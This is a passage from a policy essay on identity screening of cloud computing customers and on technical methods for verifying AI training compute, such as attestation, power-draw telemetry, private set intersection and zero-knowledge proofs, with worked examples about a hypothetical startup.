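*Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (Kelly and Saade, 2025) develops IST's plan for a consortium of providers that would look for abuse together. They recommend federated learning, in which each provider trains a detection model on its own data and shares what the model has learned but not the customer records. Reputable foreign providers could join later, followed by cybersecurity companies. Kelly and Saade advise against making government agencies standing members. Microsoft partly funded the study, and most of the working group came from cloud providers, so the study unsurprisingly favors the option providers already wanted.

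IST nevertheless has a good argument that checks at sign-up miss some malicious users. A foreign hacker can pay an American to open an account, or take over an existing one. IST's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a robust criminal market in stolen logins, often for accounts their owners no longer use. The provider may have verified the original customer correctly and still not know who is using the account now. Monitoring could reveal the change, although Kelly and Saade acknowledge that malicious accounts may sit idle or behave normally for long periods. Resellers usually cannot see what their customers do, so the original provider would have to monitor those accounts for them.

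Whether monitoring is less intrusive than asking for a name depends on the customer. An activist who writes under a pseudonym has more to fear from a file with her name than from software that looks for attack traffic. Kadaka's name is public, so it would lose more from monitoring that recorded the start time and size of its training runs. Monitoring also continues as long as the account is open, while an identity check can end at sign-up.

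False alarms are another cost. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to attackers, and its software catches 90 percent of the attackers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else:

0.90 × 1,000 = 900 attackers flagged

0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 innocent customers flagged

About eleven in every twelve flagged customers would be innocent. Emailing them a question would do little harm, but suspending their accounts or giving their names to the police could do more damage than an identity check. An abuse-deterrence program is therefore a good substitute for identity checks on small accounts only if the provider responds mildly to a first warning. Commerce's draft allowed a mild response but did not require one.

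### Two customers, two kinds of screening

Suppose a teacher in Lyon rents a server identical to that of the Ohio teacher with the family website. Here, universal screening means the 2024 identity program, and threshold screening means Egan and Heim's scheme with the threshold set at GPT-4's scale, about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Customer | Universal screening | Threshold screening |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher in Ohio | A check that she is a US person, after which the provider may delete the evidence | No check |
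| Teacher in Lyon | Name, home address, payment details and connection log, kept for two years after she leaves | No check |
| Kadaka Labs | The same records, plus a file on both founders | Depends on how the provider counts operations |

If the teacher in Lyon could not prove who she was, the provider might refuse her or give her limited access under closer monitoring. The draft called for providers to plan for such cases, including some form of redress for legitimate customers. But providers would probably find it easier to refuse a customer who pays only a few dollars a month.

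Kadaka's result depends on how the provider counts operations. Its 4,000 chips could perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day at full speed. If the provider counted every rented hour at that speed, Kadaka would receive warnings after 29 and 46 days and reach the threshold on day 58 of its sixty-day rental. If the founders had not completed the checks by then, they would lose access two days before the rental ended.

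Heim and colleagues would instead multiply the maximum by the share that chips typically achieve. At 40 percent, Kadaka's final total would be about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, too low to trigger the first warning. A drafter who wants to spare companies of Kadaka's size should specify this adjustment or choose a higher threshold, such as the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's AI order.

Screening only customers above a computing threshold does not address the hackers who prompted Trump's 2021 order, because they can attack from a small server. Egan and Heim accept that it would also miss small models that could help someone develop a biological or chemical weapon. They mention combining the two approaches, with light checks on everyone and thorough ones above the threshold. This would bring back most of the objections to universal screening, because customers with small servers, such as teachers, would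 again have to identify themselves.

### What each limit protects, and what it costs

| Limit | Objection it answers | What enforcement loses |
|---|---|---|
| High compute threshold | Mass identification; loss of anonymous speech | Attackers on small servers; small but dangerous models |
| Identify companies, not their owners | Founders' privacy; much of the conflict with EU law | People hiding behind shell companies |
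| Leave records with the provider | Disclosure without legal process; theft from the government | Early notice; a view of customers who use several providers |
| Short retention | Leaks; demands years later | Evidence of attacks discovered late |
| Purpose limits | New uses for old files | Leads in unrelated cases |
| Audits of who opens files | Misuse that nobody notices | Little except staff time |
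| Sunset clause | A rule that outlives its justification | Certainty that the rule will continue |

Leaving records with providers makes it harder to catch a customer who splits a training run among several of them. Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen threshold limits this problem. If the threshold is slightly above the compute used to train current models, and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would have to divide its run among about ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. Few companies can supply chips on that scale, and training across so many sites would be slow. But two providers could handle a run only slightly over the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest also tracking how fast a customer uses compute, since an unusually high rate can indicate part of a larger run.

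Both papers also propose letting providers exchange information to catch such customers. But a shared list of large customers would give providers that build their own models information about competitors they don't serve. Cryptographic methods could let providers look for matches without revealing their full lists.

Purpose limits are the least developed part of these proposals. Egan and Heim present it as an advantage that the government could later use their scheme's checks to enforce safety or cybersecurity standards. Critics fear this kind of expansion. A statute could name the permitted uses, such as export control and investigations of serious cyberattacks, and bar all others. Such a limit would have stopped Pakistan's tax authority from using the country's SIM register against people who had not filed returns. Investigators would lose some useful leads, and Congress would have to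 vote to add a new purpose.

Under the 2024 proposal, Commerce could have inspected a provider's written program and requested an audit of its procedures, mainly to check whether the provider was identifying customers properly. Detecting misuse would require a different audit, which would examine who opened customers' files and why, including at government agencies. The provider would need to log each access, and officials would have to state a reason for each request, which German law did not require in *Breyer v. Germany*.

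Commerce included a time limit in section 7.307, which would have let it ban or restrict individual foreigners or customers from particular countries because of cyberattacks. Each measure would have expired after 365 days unless Commerce published a notice explaining why it was still necessary. The identity program had no such limit. Egan and Heim propose regular reviews of their threshold, but a review could lower or raise it, and the scheme would continue if nobody acted.

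A sunset clause also has to cover what happens to the collected data. When Section 702 expired in June 2026, surveillance continued under orders that were still valid. If a screening law expired without a deletion date, providers would stop checking new customers but could keep the file on Kadaka's founders.

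## Technical ways to check customers and workloads without seeing their data

Deletion dates and purpose limits protect customers only if providers and officials obey these rules. Some researchers would rather give providers and officials less data to misuse. A customer could prove one fact about itself without handing over a file, and special hardware or cryptography could confirm a fact about a training run without exposing the model. In the table, the verifier is whoever wants the fact confirmed, such as a cloud provider, an auditor or a government.

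| Method | What the verifier learns | What it must trust | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital credential | One fact about a customer | The body that signed it | In use for individuals |
| Private set intersection | Which entries two lists share | That the other side entered its real list | In use for other purposes |
| Attestation | Which software a chip loaded | The chip's maker, and that nobody has tampered with the chip | In use |
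| Workload classification | The probable type of work, and when it ran | The sensor or the chip's own readings | Tested on up to eight chips; larger sites only simulated |
| Weight snapshots | Whether a training record matches what the chips held | The chips' built-in software and a jointly trusted computer cluster | Design only |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | That a model came from the stated training | The mathematics and the proof software | Tested on models of about 10 million parameters |

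### Proving one fact about a customer

Suppose a Polish data center subject to the November 2026 chip rule wants to know whether Kadaka Labs has its headquarters in a listed country. Today it would probably ask for registration papers and a list of shareholders. With a digital credential, the check could go like this:

1. Estonia's business register puts each fact about Kadaka, such as its name, headquarters and parent company, in a separate field and adds a long random number to each.
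2. The register computes a hash of every field, a short fingerprint from which nobody can work back to the contents. It signs the set of hashes and gives everything to Kadaka.
3. Kadaka sends the data center the signed hashes, along with the headquarters field and its random number.
4. The data center hashes that field itself, finds the result in the signed set and checks the register's signature.

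The data center learns that Kadaka is in Estonia but cannot read the other fields. Without the random numbers, it could hash every plausible shareholder's name until one matched.

This version still reveals the country, although the data center only needed to know that it was not on the list. Kadaka also shows the same signed hashes each time, so two providers could compare them and recognize the customer. An anonymous credential avoids both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Kadaka's software would prove that it holds the register's signature on a headquarters field naming a country not on the list, without showing the field or the signature. *Digital Identity Wallets* (2025), a paper from the EDPS, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, describes anonymous credentials as an old idea that few services have adopted.

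Proving that a customer is not on a sanctions list is harder, because the list keeps changing and a dated statement from the register would soon be obsolete. Kadaka could instead prove that its signed name matches no entry on today's public list, but a simple proof would rule out only exact matches. Sanctions lists contain aliases and names transliterated from other alphabets, so banks also look for near matches. Company registration numbers would work better where the lists include them.

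The EU is building a large system for such credentials. By 24 December 2026, every member state must offer a digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds official credentials. In an example from the European Commission, a museum visitor proves her age for a youth discount without revealing her exact date of birth. Some countries will probably miss the deadline or start with a basic version, according to experts in Biometric Update's *Will the EUDI Wallet be ready in 2026?*. The consultancy GDPRLocal's guide, *EU Digital Identity Wallet*, reports that the Commission has publicly acknowledged uneven progress.

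These wallets mainly serve individuals, so they could be more useful for identifying Kadaka's founders than for proving who owns the company. The Commission proposed a separate wallet for businesses in November 2025. Some US states issue mobile driver's licenses that can share single fields. Under the 2024 proposal, the teacher in Ohio might have used one to show a US address without revealing her date of birth.

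Anonymous credentials conflict with one purpose of screening, because a customer who proves only that she is not on a list leaves no name for investigators. As a compromise, she could give the provider her name in encrypted form, and an outside body could hold the key and use it only under a court order. The main benefit for Kadaka would be that the provider would not need the founders' passports and home addresses.

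### Comparing customer lists

Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. Two cloud providers could use it to look for customers who split a training run between them.

Each provider converts every customer's registration number, x, into another number, h(x), using the same public formula. Provider A raises its results to a secret power a, and provider B raises its own to a secret power b. They exchange the results, and each applies its secret power to the other's numbers. Because

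(h(x)ᵃ)ᵇ = (h(x)ᵇ)ᵃ,

a customer on both lists produces the same final number. The providers do the arithmetic in a system where nobody can feasibly work out the secret powers, so the remaining numbers look random. For a few thousand companies, this takes seconds on an ordinary computer. Web browsers use related methods to check whether a password appears in a collection of stolen ones.

A provider could cheat by adding its competitor's suspected customers to its own list, so an auditor would have to check the lists. A match shows only that a company rents from both providers, so they would need a further protocol to add up its total compute use privately.

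*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a more revealing system, in which providers report every customer's total compute twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor. It also recommends a platform for providers to share information. If providers first compared customer lists privately, they could report only the customers whose combined use across providers exceeded a threshold.

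### What a chip can attest

Confidential computing protects a customer's data from the cloud provider. The processor encrypts whatever leaves a protected part of the hardware, so the provider's staff cannot read it. Nvidia's H100 and its successors support it. On a single H100, it typically slows language-model queries by less than 7 percent. The slowdown could be larger for a run like Kadaka's, which also has to protect the traffic among thousands of chips.

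Attestation lets an outside verifier check what software a chip is running. When the chip starts, it hashes the software it loads. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hashes, using a key its manufacturer built in. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software it accepts. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.

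A valid attestation shows which program a genuine chip loaded, but not what the program did afterwards. If Kadaka brings its own training code, a verifier who has never seen that code cannot tell from the hash what the code does. Attestation is more useful when it identifies a small program that both sides have inspected, such as one that counts operations.

People with physical access to such hardware have broken its guarantees. This matters much more when the verifier suspects the data center than when it suspects a cloud customer such as Kadaka, which never touches the chips it rents.

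Governments that distrust each other face the second situation. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to check compliance with an agreement on large-scale AI: the chips' security features, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They conclude that the chip features would eventually give the clearest view of what chips are doing but still pose severe security problems, and that some existing chips might have to be replaced.

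### Telling training from other work

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested how well a chip's readings reveal what a customer is running. The study used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, collected once a second from 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and did not measurably slow the chips. Accuracy fell as low as 43 percent on the hardest disguised workloads.

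The software also misclassified about 3 percent of other work as training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that classification becomes less accurate when a customer splits its training across several providers.

A cloud provider can generally trust these readings because its customers do not control the underlying machine. An outside inspector who distrusts the provider needs a separate sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy.

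In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. He recorded an H200's supply current during permitted work and had software flag anything that looked different. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One event is weak evidence for a rate, but at that rate, separate monitors on Kadaka's 4,000 chips would raise about 450 false alarms an hour. The monitor could also miss training without any sign of failure if the original recording was incomplete or corrupt.

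A single power meter for a whole building would avoid the need for thousands of separate monitors. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated data. They detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute periods. That would mean about three false alarms a day, though combining a day's readings reduced them to 3 in 2,000 simulated days. The method still needs a test on a real data center. Because it detects only the rhythm, bulk inference could also set it off.

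Power sensors can be a privacy risk too. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of AI models. In their tests, the classifier worked almost as well after they reduced the sampling rate 256-fold. A rule could therefore require a meter with a low sampling rate, which would probably give a thief less information. It would still show when a training run began and ended, which a developer may want to keep from competitors.

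*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers limiting the speed of connections between chips, which could allow inference but block large training runs. An inspector would then need to know less about what the chips were doing, but the paper acknowledges numerous drawbacks.

Network taps could provide stronger evidence than power readings. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices that hash all the data entering or leaving a data center and send the verifier only the hashes. The verifier would later choose some at random, and the operator would produce the matching data inside a secure facility. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would catch it with a probability of

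1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96 percent.

Nobody has built the device yet. The operator would also have to store the traffic, including what users wrote to AI models, for later checks. The verifier would see little of it, but the data center would hold a large new collection of private conversations.

### Checking a training record against snapshots

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check training after the fact. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would copy the model weights in its memory and log a hash of them. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights at different stages. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, collect the logged hashes and ask the developer for the matching records.

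The developer would load the record onto a small offline computer cluster that both sides trusted. Software there would rerun short stretches of the training, compare the resulting weights with the record and check whether the run had broken any rule. Only the outcome of these checks would leave the cluster.

Inspectors would not have to visit every chip. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 314 of them for a year, enough for about 10²⁵ operations. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 percent of the 314 will have logged one within a month. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is then 0.00314 × 0.95, or about 0.003. For a 90 percent chance of finding at least one such chip, inspectors would have to examine

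ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.003) ≈ 770 chips a year.

For a run the size of GPT-3 (about 3 × 10²³ operations), the figure would be around 24,000. The scheme therefore suits rules with a high threshold. Shavit's scheme guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the legal limit, because snapshots from the early part of a forbidden run look the same as snapshots from a permitted one.

Small customers could still face demands for records under this scheme. A hash does not show how large a training run was, so anyone who had trained on an inspected chip would have to produce a record. In a cloud, the provider owns the chips but Kadaka has the records, and Kadaka would have to store copies of its weights until the inspectors had finished. Each copy of a large model's weights may take up terabytes.

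The main unsolved problem is forgery. Small hardware variations keep a rerun from reproducing the weights exactly, so the verifier has to accept a near match. Researchers have not proved that a false record could never pass. *SciCheck* (2026) makes cheating harder by having the developer commit to hashes of its saved weights before a random draw decides which stretches of training to rerun. The developer can then delete the copies that were not drawn, which reduces storage. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a record that contains attestations made during training and a compact summary of the weights to compare with the finished model.

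### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace the inspectors and the trusted cluster. The developer would commit to its data and weights by publishing hashes, express every training step as equations, and produce a short proof that all the equations hold. The verifier would learn that the committed model came from the stated procedure, but nothing about the data or weights.

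These proofs are still far too slow for the most advanced models. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compared published systems. One called Kaizen needed 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image model with about 10 million parameters, though a verifier could check the proof in 0.13 seconds. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take

100,000 × 882 seconds ≈ 2.8 years.

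A large language model can have over 10,000 times as many parameters. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, also describes training as substantially harder to prove than inference. Proofs may become practical sooner for fine-tuning, which involves less computation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that publishes commitments to the dataset and training settings, along with a proof of the result.

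Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by having the developer prove how well the finished model predicts test passages. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the passages. They estimate that the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, based on adding up times for separate parts of the calculation. But this method cannot enforce a compute limit, because it does not measure how much computation went into the model.

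### Proving that a run stayed under a limit

Suppose Kadaka must show that its sixty-day run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The provider's billing records cannot settle the question, because they show only the maximum of 2 × 10²⁵ and not the likely total of about 8 × 10²⁴. (If the limit were 10²⁶, the bill would be proof enough, and nobody would need special hardware.)

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a security processor to each AI chip. The processors would pass signed receipts along with the results of each calculation, recording how many operations had gone into them. Kadaka's proof could combine these receipts with attestation:

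| Stage | What happens | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Kadaka commits to its random starting weights | A hash |
| During the run | The processors count operations, sign receipts and hash any data from outside | Nothing |
| After the run | Kadaka commits to the receipts and the finished weights | Two hashes |
| Check | An attested program traces the receipts back to the starting weights and compares the total with 10²⁵ | A signed "below the limit" |

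The verifier would not see the exact total, the model, the data or the code. Without the hashes of outside data, a developer could bring in the results of earlier computation and leave that work out of the count. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that the log would take up about 30 megabytes for a million sources of computation. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the attested program in the last step, since adding up receipts is far less work than training a model. The verifier would still have to trust the processors that signed the receipts.

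These security processors remain a proposal. Baker and colleagues expect people to be able to get around both chip-based checks and external sensors until researchers make substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programs and interviews closer to ready because these need little new technology.

A power meter is simpler, but it gives only a rough limit on computation because the energy used per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this uncertainty on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. Extra checks, including rerunning the declared work, reduced the figure to 5.9 percent. If the same percentages applied to Kadaka's chips, about 2.3 × 10²⁵ hidden operations could go undetected with the meter alone, more than twice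 the limit. The extra checks would reduce that to about 1.2 × 10²⁴, and Kadaka could show that it had complied.

The receipts also cover only the run that Kadaka declares. Kadaka could train another model on older chips without security processors, so a verifier would need an account of all the chips Kadaka uses.

A proof about a training run also doesn't identify who is behind it. Kadaka could sign the hash of its starting weights with the key from its digital credential, which would link the run to a company registered in Estonia. But Kadaka could be training the model for someone else, or someone could have stolen the key. The provider would still have to find out who was paying for the chips and who would receive the finished model.
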